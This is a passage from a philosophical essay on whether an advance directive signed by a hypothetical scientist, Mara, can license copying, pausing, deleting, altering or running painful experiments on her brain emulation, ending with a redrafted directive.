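The laboratory learns more from a refusal than from agreement. A refusal contradicts the consent Mara signed, so a faithful copy would not refuse merely by repeating her. It does not show that the emulation feels anything, but it does show how someone with Mara's values chooses when the experiment is about to happen to them.

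### Whether a refusal needs proof of experience

The laboratory might accept all this and still say that a refusal counts only if the emulation has experiences, which it should first have to prove.

Nobody can prove that they are conscious in the philosophical sense, and surgeons do not ask for such proof from a patient who says "stop." If a laboratory required it from an emulation before letting it withdraw consent, no emulation could ever use its right to refuse.

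The opposite rule, that any plea counts, is too generous, because a doll with a recorded voice can say "stop". *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) adopts an intermediate assumption, that a system deserves moral consideration if our evidence gives a non-negligible chance that it has moral interests of its own. The doll does not meet this standard, but an accurate brain emulation probably does, even by the estimate of Mara, who put the chance that IIT was false at 5%.

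In *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that computer systems capable of experience are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. Respondents were not judging whether any particular emulation would have experiences, so the laboratory cannot simply replace Mara's 5% with their 90%. But it would struggle to present her estimate as the expert consensus.

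A believer in IIT can object that stopping the research may also harm patients, who could go without a treatment it would have produced. This is a serious objection to a rule that every refusal must end the research, but revoking consent only removes the permission. The laboratory is then where it would have been if nobody had signed, proposing to run painful experiments on an unwilling subject that might be conscious. It can still appeal to the small chance that the emulation has experiences and to the value of the research, but it can't also claim that the subject agreed. Anyone who thinks autonomy matters even without experience will count the refusal whatever that chance is.

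### What the laboratory has to provide

An emulation can refuse only while it is running, so the laboratory should not treat a stored file's silence as agreement, and the first run should contain no experiments. Pausing the emulation as soon as it begins to complain does not respect its refusal, because the pause prevents it from refusing.

Somebody must also tell the emulation about the directive. It will probably remember signing, but it will not know how the laboratory has interpreted "experiments" in the decades since, what hardware it is running on, or how many other copies exist. The laboratory could easily mislead it about all of this. Bradley and Saad describe an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her in false surroundings, sometimes letting her believe that she has escaped. When she makes a choice it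 dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's consent to being monitored would be morally objectionable if it depended on this deception and brainwashing. The laboratory could likewise use such methods to make an emulation sincerely agree to pain research, but agreement obtained that way would be worthless.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital minds that can feel should at least be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their present circumstances. Mara's emulation would therefore need a way to communicate during the experiments. Patients in MRI scanners often hold a rubber bulb that they can squeeze to call for help. The emulation needs an equivalent if an experiment disconnects its speech and simulated limbs, and the signal should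 also reach someone outside the laboratory.

Next, someone independent should assess the emulation's capacity, because the laboratory might treat the refusal itself as a symptom. Mara believed for thirty years that no digital computer could feel, and her emulation now insists that it can feel, so the laboratory could conclude that the emulation is malfunctioning. But a competent scientist should give up a theory when faced with apparent evidence against it. The assessor should ask whether the emulation understands the study and can weigh its reasons, and should ignore whether it still agrees with Mara. If the emulation lacks capacity, the laboratory should look for its last competent decision before going back to the directive.

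None of these safeguards works unless the emulation is also protected from rollback. If it refuses at noon and the laboratory restores a state saved that morning, the emulation will not remember refusing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. As stated, the ban would still let the laboratory restart from the morning state or the original scan, since both were saved before the emulation objected. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to record each refusal with the scan and apply it to every later run until an emulation that knew about the refusal chose to lift it.

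In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models play characters who debated a constitution for a community of AI agents. Of the 40 resulting constitutions, 35 contained rules on consent to modification. One clause banned forcing an agent back to a prior state without its consent, except as an audited last resort. Ricaud and Galushko noticed that none of the clauses covered whether consent given before a reset would bind the agent that exists after it. Human rules on consent presuppose that the person who agrees to an act still exists afterward, but resetting an agent may leave a different one in its place.

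Suppose Mara's emulation agrees at noon to one painful session, after which the laboratory will reset it to its state at breakfast. After the reset, the emulation won't remember agreeing. The laboratory has to ask again before another session, because the emulation is either a separate individual who never agreed or the same person, who agreed only to the session that is now over. An earlier refusal should still count after the reset, even though an earlier agreement does not, because the laboratory would lose a session by wrongly honouring a refusal but could torture someone by wrongly relying on an agreement.

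### When 12 of 100 copies refuse

Suppose the laboratory meets all these conditions and asks 100 copies, each in its own simulated room, whether they will take part in a pain study. Eighty-eight agree and 12 refuse. The laboratory could let each copy decide for itself, cancel the study if any copy refuses, or let the majority decide for all.

| Rule | Copies that take part | Unwilling copies made to take part | Willing copies turned away |
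|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| A single veto stops the study | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| The majority decides for all | 100 | 12 | 0 |

Majority rule is the hardest to defend. People accept votes on matters they have to settle together, such as where to build a road, but one copy can take part while another stays out. The 88 copies in the majority will not feel what the other 12 feel, so they have no more authority over those 12 than Mara had.

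The case for a veto is that all 100 copies were the same person a short time ago. If 12 of them refuse, the other 88 may have agreed only because of a small difference in their mood or in how the researcher asked. But if each copy independently has a 12% chance of refusing, the chance that none of the 100 refuses is about three in a million. Even if each has only a 1% chance, it is 37%. A study could therefore fail with 100 copies and pass easily with five, although the signer's attitude was the same in both cases.

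Letting each copy decide respects both groups, and it is the best rule for experiments that affect only the copy concerned. But the laboratory could abuse this rule by dropping the 12 that refused, duplicating 12 of the willing copies, and reporting that all 100 subjects had consented. To prevent this, the laboratory should publish the original count and not fill the empty places. The 12 must also be able to leave the study without being deleted for leaving.

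Some decisions affect every copy, such as whether to publish a memory they all share. One copy's agreement would expose the others, so a veto makes more sense in those cases. The laboratory should also tell the 88 who agreed about the refusals and give them time to reconsider. Some may change their minds when they learn that 12 people who share their memories and values said no.

### Asking until the answer is yes

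A laboratory that runs one emulation at a time can find a willing subject by restarting the emulation from the scan and asking again after each refusal. Suppose Mara's emulation has an independent 20% chance of agreeing on each run. The chance that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the laboratory has about an 89% chance of getting at least one agreement within ten runs.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one agreement |
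|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

If an emulation agreed in only 1 of every 100 runs on average, a laboratory that ran it 500 times would still have a 99% chance of getting at least one agreement. A signed form from one run would therefore show very little about what Mara's emulation generally wants, unless the laboratory also disclosed how many times it had asked.

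In practice the runs would not be independent. A digital computer that starts from the same state with the same inputs can give the same answer every time, so the laboratory would have to change something, such as the wording of the request or the time of day, and would learn which changes helped. Bradley and Saad's imaginary company discovers that Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. A laboratory could search in the same way for the state in which Mara's emulation was most agreeable, and might need far fewer than ten attempts.

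The laboratory could reasonably reply that researchers who approach ten strangers and find one volunteer do nothing wrong, and that if the ten runs are different individuals, the tenth can consent for itself. But the nine strangers who refuse go home, whereas if the laboratory erased the first nine runs to make way for the next, it may have killed nine people for refusing. If all ten runs were Mara, she did not change her mind the tenth time, because she could not remember her reasons for refusing the first nine times.

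The laboratory could partly address this by telling the tenth emulation about the earlier refusals and letting it read what the other nine had said. The emulation would probably also want to know what had happened to them. If it still agreed after a few days' thought, its consent would be worth much more.

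## What a directive could license in copying, pausing, deletion and experiments

Mara signed once for copying, pausing, deletion and experiments, but a signature that is good enough for one of these acts may be worthless for another. The laboratory can end a pause whenever it likes, while erasing every saved state of an emulation is irreversible. It can ask a running emulation about an experiment, but it cannot ask a copy beforehand whether it wants to be made.

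### Copying

If emulations have experience, each copy is another subject whom the laboratory can pause, delete or experiment on under the same directive, even though making the copy hurts nobody at the time. If the laboratory makes 100 copies of Mara's emulation, her permission to delete an emulation applies to all 100.

Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, other things being equal, even if the runs match exactly. On this view, a laboratory that repeated a ten-minute pain session on ten identical copies to check its results would cause 100 minutes of pain. Some people doubt that an exact repetition adds anything, but this doubt would soon stop applying to copies that met different people or heard different questions, because they would no longer be exact repetitions.

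The laboratory also could not make up for the pain by treating other copies well. Bradley and Saad argue that benefits in one life do not compensate for harms in another. A thief who steals from you does not repair the wrong by giving a stranger a generous present.

The only way to undo copying is to delete the copy, so a laboratory that makes 100 copies and later runs short of money faces a much harder problem than it did before copying. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* proposes that people who create new beings have a responsibility to provide fairly for them. If Mara left $500,000 to her emulation and it were divided among 100 copies, each would get $5,000, which might not pay for much computing. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property, and whether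 inactive backups should also get a share.

Before the first run, the laboratory can ask only Mara for consent, but afterwards it can ask a running emulation whether it is willing to be copied. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists proposed rights for emulations, including the right to choose whether to copy oneself. But if copies are separate people, an emulation that agrees to be copied has agreed only to share its memories, and has not agreed to anything on the new copy's behalf.

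If the emulation is only data, Mara can allow as many copies as she likes. If each copy would be her, she can choose to have many copies run, though each copy could later refuse what she had planned for it. If each would be someone else, her permission gives the laboratory access to the scan, but the laboratory must still justify creating that person, which it can hardly do if it intends to hurt them.

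### Why laboratories would copy the most willing signers

Directives could create the underclass of compliant copies that Bostrom and Shulman warn about even if nobody were forced to sign one. Suppose 1,000 people sign directives, with 990 allowing one emulation each and ten allowing 1,000 each. If laboratories use every permission, there will be 10,990 emulations, and 91% of them will come from ten people. A visitor who interviewed emulations at random would conclude that almost everybody was content to be copied on such a scale.

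Signers like Mara are likely to be among the ten. She asked for no payment, pain relief or end date because she thought these would protect nobody. A functionalist just as eager to help patients would bargain over every session. The laboratory can see that Mara's directive costs less and sets fewer conditions without having an opinion about consciousness.

Her emulation might also cause the laboratory less trouble. Bradley and Saad point out that the company in their example has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which it could do without preventing the suffering itself. An emulation that still believed in IIT could help the laboratory do this by assuring inspectors, between sessions, that its screams were not signs of suffering.

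If people's estimates of the chance that an emulation can feel are scattered around the truth, the people who sign the broadest directives will tend to have underestimated it, which is another reason to be wary of those directives. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. When several oil companies bid for the same field, the winner is often the one whose geologists most overestimated the oil. Mara can reply that her estimate is low because she has studied the question. That may be so, but a laboratory that recruits people for their willingness does not test what they know.

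A limit on copies would reduce this problem only if it applied to all laboratories together, since ten laboratories could otherwise run 100 copies each. Paying signers the same for narrow directives as for broad ones would also help. Bostrom and Shulman go further, saying that society must regulate digital reproduction to prevent the creation of minds that would not have good enough lives. They think a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run, because software can multiply so much faster than people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also says that anyone with enough hardware can reproduce a program quickly and exactly.

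### Pausing

A pause probably feels like nothing, even to an emulation that has experiences. General anaesthesia is similar, but the patient has usually agreed to a particular operation and expects to wake the same day. An anaesthetist stays with her throughout, and her family will ask questions if she does not wake. A paused emulation may have none of these protections, and it cannot complain while paused.

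A paused emulation would miss whatever happened until it was resumed. In 2003 Terry Wallis, an American, began to speak again 19 years after a car crash. His baby daughter had grown up, and he thought that Ronald Reagan was still president. An emulation could lose as many years in what seemed to it like an instant. Resuming the run would restore its thoughts at the point where they stopped, but not the years it could have spent with a spouse.

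The laboratory could achieve nearly the same effect as a pause by running the emulation very slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, one week of the emulation's life would take about 19 years. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can deal properly with people outside the computer. A directive that limits pauses therefore needs to limit slow running too.

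A long pause can also become a way to avoid a decision, because no one at the laboratory has to admit to ending the emulation's life. Sandberg told Live Science that death may involve suffering and always irreversibly stops experience and identity. A stored emulation has not died in that sense, because somebody could still restart it. But if nobody ever does, it loses as much as it would have if it had been deleted.

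Fertility clinics face a milder version of this with frozen embryos. In the United Kingdom, patients can store embryos for up to 55 years but have to renew their consent every ten. If they don't, the clinic eventually lets the embryos perish. An emulation that has already lived needs the opposite default, so that if nobody renews the arrangement, someone has to wake it and ask what it wants.

The duty to restart Mara's emulation should pass to a trustee who has the saved state, money to run it and a date on which to act. It should not simply be left to the laboratory, which could go bankrupt as easily as a cryonics society could run short of money. That happened to one in California in the 1970s, and bodies in its vault at Chatsworth thawed.

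BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* raises the question of whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. Occasional runs would give a stored emulation a chance to object, but they might also make it miserable if it learned each time that more of its friends had died. At the first restart, the trustee should ask the emulation whether it wants the runs to continue.

If the emulation is data, pausing it needs no more justification than closing a file. If it is Mara, she can agree in advance to be paused, as she could agree to an anaesthetic, but the emulation can refuse the next pause if it is awake and competent. If it is a different person, the laboratory needs the emulation's own agreement, except in an emergency that leaves no time to ask.

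### Deletion

What a laboratory destroys when it deletes something depends on what else it has kept.

Erasing a scan that has never been run ends no one's experience. If the emulation would have been someone else, erasing the scan is like deciding not to have a child, but if it would have been Mara, erasing the only scan removes her last chance to wake. She can choose to have it erased, as a patient can refuse resuscitation. A laboratory that erased it against her wishes would be like a doctor who could revive a patient and decided not to.

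A one-minute-old copy has experienced almost nothing beyond what the original scan records. On Hayworth's view, which puts most weight on memories, deleting it may be little worse than forgetting a minute, while on the branching view it is a death. The two views differ mostly over whether the copy loses its future. A patient who takes a sedative before a dental operation may forget an hour, but she still has the rest of her life. If the surviving copies are other people, the deleted copy has lost everything that would have come after its first minute. Bradley and Saad suggest that an emulation could lose more by dying than a human being normally does, because it might have lived indefinitely, and this reasoning applies even to a copy that is one minute old.

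After ten years, an emulation may have learned a language, changed its mind about IIT and made friends who would mourn it. A backup from the previous night would preserve nearly all of this, but the original scan would preserve none. Sandberg uses the term "partial deaths" for cases where a destroyed emulation is restored from a backup and loses only the memories formed since. If he is right that these are less bad than complete deaths, the harm of destroying an emulation depends more on the age of its last backup than on how long it has existed.

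Frequent backups are only a partial answer. Bradley and Saad object that backups reduce the risk of wrongful destruction by multiplying the risk of wrongful creation, since a backup saves a life only if somebody runs it. They also ask when a company should make backups and what would stop anyone from eventually destroying them. Mara's laboratory could back up her emulation every night for ten years and then delete every backup when its lease ended.

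Deleting the last copy, along with the scan and every backup, leaves nothing to restore. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction, describes an uploaded man whose copies all want at least one of them to survive indefinitely. A copy with this attitude might accept its own deletion while others remained, but not if it were the last. A copy that thinks of itself as a separate person would have little reason to care whether others remained, since its own death would be just as complete either way.

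On the data view, Mara can order any of these deletions, including the last. If the emulation is Mara, she can have an unused scan erased, but once the emulation is awake, it also gets a say. If it is someone else, her instructions can cover only files that nobody has yet run. In the last two cases, the laboratory can nearly always ask a running emulation before deleting it, and it can't undo a mistaken deletion without a recent backup.

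### Flawed emulations

An emulation that works badly may be unable to answer questions about how it should be treated. To build a good one, modellers would probably try many settings, run each version for a while and keep the best. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues in this work. Throwing away a faulty emulation of Mara, unlike an ordinary faulty model, might mean throwing away a woman who cannot remember her husband's name and does not understand why she can't move her legs.

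*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) gives an overview of what responsible policy for the field should consider. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg reasons that if doctors may not end the life of a human being with a mental illness, a laboratory may not end the life of an emulation that develops the same illness. He recognizes that this could leave society with a growing number of emulation "patients" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure. He told Live Science that scientists have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and that it is uncertain whether scientists may store such emulations and try to build a better version.

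Building a better emulation would not obviously help the one in storage. If Mara's second emulation wakes with its memory intact, the first is still a confused person in storage, unless the laboratory can use what it has learned to repair it. Storing the first emulation is easier to defend as a treatment for it than as a way to make room for another attempt.

When a patient is in agony that no drug relieves, doctors may have to choose between letting it continue and sedating her heavily, perhaps until she dies. A laboratory can instead pause a suffering emulation at once and take a month to decide what to do. It should therefore pause first, whatever it thinks about deletion, and set a date for somebody outside the laboratory to review the case.

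If the emulation is Mara and cannot make decisions, her directive saying when she would want treatment to end would work much like the medical directives that Dworkin defends. If it is someone else, a guardian would have to consider the emulation's own interests, and Mara's wishes would be useful mainly as evidence of what someone so like her might prefer. If it is only data, the laboratory can discard it and try again.

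### Experiments

Scientists already cause volunteers pain on purpose, commonly by having them hold one hand in near-freezing water until the pain becomes too much. The laboratory usually sets a time limit of a few minutes, even for people who would go on longer. A committee approves the study in advance, and nobody expects a lasting injury.

The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, contains most of the principles behind such limits. It says that experimenters should avoid all unnecessary physical and mental suffering and never take more risk than the problem's humanitarian importance justifies. The subject must be free to stop when continuing seems impossible. The scientist in charge must also be ready to stop if an injury becomes likely, whether or not the subject asks. Nobody should begin an experiment if they have reason to believe it will kill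 or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting physicians are also the subjects.

These rules limit what even a consenting adult may undergo. Surgeons will take a kidney from a healthy volunteer but not a heart. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of men who had injured one another during consensual sadomasochistic sex. Many people think that judgment interfered too much in private life, but few of them would let a laboratory do whatever a volunteer signed for, because a laboratory has money, authority and an interest in the results.

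According to Live Science, Sandberg considers it an open question whether an emulation with a backup may volunteer for very painful or even lethal experiments, on the understanding that the laboratory will delete the suffering copy and replace it. Current attitudes to self-experimentation rule this out because they treat certain acts as never acceptable for science. Sandberg notes that people's ideas of unacceptable suffering and risk have changed over time.

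Jesse Lazear, an American army doctor studying yellow fever in Cuba, died in September 1900, probably after letting an infected mosquito bite him. If he had been an emulation backed up on the morning of the bite, his colleagues could have restored him with less than a fortnight missing, and his children would still have had a father. Much of our reluctance to let volunteers risk their lives comes from losses like this, so a backup removes much of the reason to limit the risk of death they may accept.

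A backup would not have spared him the fever. One copy would still have spent a week dying, and if it was a separate person from the one restored, it would have gained nothing from the restoration. Deleting the copy would also leave no one to report that the pain had been worse than expected, or to need care after the study. The limit on injury could therefore be higher for emulations than for living volunteers, but a backup is no reason to raise the limit on pain.

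There should be strong evidence that the volunteer agrees. Bradley and Saad say that people rightly demand much better evidence of informed consent for donating a kidney to a stranger than for routine treatment, because the donation does not primarily benefit the donor. American transplant centres must give each living donor an advocate who does not work for the recipient's team. An emulation that volunteers to undergo pain needs a similar advocate.

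Time limits in a directive need to account for how fast the emulation runs. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If the laboratory ran the emulation a thousand times faster than a living brain, a one-hour session would last nearly six weeks for the emulation. A committee that approved "one hour" without asking about speed could approve a session long enough to amount to torture.

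The committee should also ask whether the experiment needs a whole person. Sandberg suggests giving virtual laboratory animals virtual painkillers, or leaving out their pain systems. Bradley and Saad warn that disabling an emulation's pain centre could harm it by making it function less well, and a study of pain cannot leave pain out. But some research on how injury signals travel through the spinal cord might need only a model of the spinal cord. Bostrom and Shulman say there may be less excuse for harming digital minds than human beings, because developers may find it easier to build digital minds that achieve the same goal without suffering. They were writing about harm to computer characters in entertainment, but their reasoning applies at least as well to research.

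Cision's *Can software suffer?* discusses whether emulations would be accurate enough to be worthwhile scientific tools. Pain researchers therefore face a trade-off. If an emulation does not respond to pain as people do, the results will not help patients. But the more closely its processing matches theirs, the more reason a functionalist has to think that it feels pain. Mara escapes this trade-off only if IIT is true and the emulation runs on hardware that would not be conscious under that theory.

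### Changing what the emulation wants

The easiest way for a laboratory to get around an emulation's refusal is to alter the emulation so that it no longer wants to refuse. The laboratory could weaken its memory of the last session or strengthen its desire to please the staff. In Bradley and Saad's example, engineers induce stress, anxiety or fear whenever Emma has a thought they don't want her to have, until she stops having it. They also give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values, so that she is unlikely to notice what they have done.

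Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design an artificial mind with particular motives, though they say some ways of doing it may be wrong. The best-known test case is Sun Probe, which Bradley and Saad take from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Sun Probe is a conscious scientific instrument whose makers have given it a deep desire to dive into the Sun. It knows they gave it this desire, approves, and feels immense pleasure as it dissolves and transmits its last readings.

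Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that a being eager to die for a sufficiently trivial mission would lack self-respect, and that making such a being would be wrong. Its makers may also have given it no chance to examine its values and change them. Bradley and Saad add that Emma's case is worse because nobody could create her with the desired values, so the company has to alter someone who already has other values.

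Changing the motives of Mara's emulation would also override existing wishes, because it wakes with hers, including a strong wish not to be in pain. Suppose the laboratory offers two changes before a session. One makes pain bother the emulation less, as morphine does for some patients. The other leaves the pain unchanged but makes the emulation reluctant to press the stop button. An emulation might sensibly accept the first as pain relief, but the second only makes the laboratory's work easier.

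A directive should therefore forbid any change that makes an emulation more willing to take part. For other changes to memory or motive, the emulation should decide beforehand, while it still has the values that the change would affect. The laboratory could also keep an unaltered copy running, if that copy was willing, to watch the session and stop it if something looked wrong. That copy would know better than anyone how Mara behaves when she is only pretending to cope. It could not, however, consent to a session on the altered copy's behalf.

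If the emulation is data, Mara can permit all of these alterations, though she may not want a laboratory to publish what an edited version of her says. If it is Mara, she could agree to some of them, but a change that removes her ability to withdraw would take away the safeguard that makes her agreement to research acceptable. If it is someone else, she cannot agree to any of them for it.

### The four acts compared

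The table is for an accurate emulation that can make its own decisions. The last three columns show what Mara could permit by signing, on each view.

| Act | At stake if the emulation has experience | Can anyone undo it? | Can the laboratory ask first? | If it is only data | If it is Mara | If it is someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A new subject, exposed to every other permission | Only by deleting the copy | It can ask a running emulation, but not the new copy | Any number, on her terms | Copies of herself, each free to refuse later | Use of the scan, if the new person will have a good life |
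| Pausing | Lost time, lost contact and no power to object | Yes, if someone restarts it, but the missed years are gone | Yes, except in an emergency | Any pause | Short pauses with a restart date, unless the emulation refuses | Nothing, because the emulation decides |
| Deletion | Its future, and all it has learned since the last backup | No, apart from what a backup holds | Yes | Any deletion | Erasing a scan that nobody has run | Erasing a scan that nobody has run |
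| Experiments | Pain, fear and changes to memory or motives | A rollback removes the memory, but the pain has happened | Yes, before each session | Any experiment, on her terms | Research within the usual limits, unless the emulation refuses | Nothing, because the emulation decides |

When an emulation is too badly flawed to make its own decisions, Mara's wishes would matter more if the emulation is Mara. If it is someone else, a guardian would decide for it.

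### Mara's directive, rewritten

Mara has no standard form to copy. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, is still developing an ethics framework that will cover informed consent. The fictional LoadBear has written his own terms. He asks anyone who runs him not to torture him, to let him contact people outside, and either to give him a reasonable chance of paying off the cost of running him or to set him free. In return he promises to keep his word, which gives his operators a reason to leave him switched on.

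His terms depend on operators who want his cooperation. A pain laboratory may not need any, so Mara also needs somebody who can enforce hers. Sandberg has proposed that emulations should have legal protection for the hardware they run on, or own it, because it is in a sense their body. Chomanski remarks that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could hire an agency before the scan to protect them afterwards. Mara could do this whichever view is right, by paying a trustee in advance and letting the emulation replace the trustee if it is dissatisfied. Her four clauses might then read:

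> The laboratory may start one emulation from my scan once my trustee confirms that there is enough money and hardware to keep it running. It may start another only if a running emulation agrees and the trustee confirms the same for the new one. There may never be more than five in total, including those that have ended. Permission to copy expires ten years after the first run, or as soon as any emulation of me withdraws it. The laboratory may pause an emulation that agrees, or one in severe distress that nothing else relieves. Running an emulation slowly without its agreement counts as a pause. Every pause must end within 30 days, but a court may extend it by up to a year at a time if restarting would only bring back the distress. My trustee will keep the saved state and enough money to run it, and must restart the emulation on time if the laboratory does not. The laboratory may erase my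 scan if nobody has run it and my trustee confirms that I asked for this. It may delete an emulation that has run only if that emulation asks and repeats the request to my trustee a week later, and the law allows it. If an emulation cannot decide for itself, a court must apply the rules it would apply to a living patient. Permission to delete one emulation covers no other and ends if that emulation changes its mind. The laboratory may carry out painful experiments without the emulation's agreement only while an independent panel puts the chance that an emulation on the hardware has experiences below 1 in 1,000. Otherwise, it needs the emulation's agreement to each session and the approval of an ethics committee, which must allow no more pain than it would for a living volunteer, measured in the emulation's own time. Nobody may alter an emulation to make it more willing. A session ends at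 the agreed time, or earlier if the emulation, my trustee or an observer stops it.

Someone who thinks the emulation is only data would accept the limit on copies because it helps protect Mara's privacy. They would also accept the part of clause 4 that allows research on hardware that almost certainly cannot feel. They would reject the duty to restart paused emulations and the restrictions on deletion, because these cost money and, in their view, benefit nobody. Mara might keep both anyway as insurance against being wrong about IIT, since people insure their houses against much less likely events.

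Someone who thinks the emulation is Mara would accept most of the new wording, since it leaves decisions to her later self, but might object to the ceiling on pain. If an emulation understands a study, has a backup and wants to endure more than a committee would allow a living volunteer, the ceiling stops a competent adult from making a sacrifice for others. A supporter of the ceiling can answer that the laboratory could copy an unusually brave volunteer as easily as an unusually compliant one, and would have good reason to look for both.

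Someone who thinks the emulation is another person would accept all the protections but deny that they should depend on Mara's generosity. Leaving out clause 3 would not make it permissible to kill the emulation. On this view, the law should impose the restrictions on deletion and experiments whatever the directive says. Clause 1 would also need a stricter condition, because money and hardware can keep an emulation running without giving it a life worth having. The trustee would have to ask how the new person would spend their time, and refuse permission if they would be used only for pain research.
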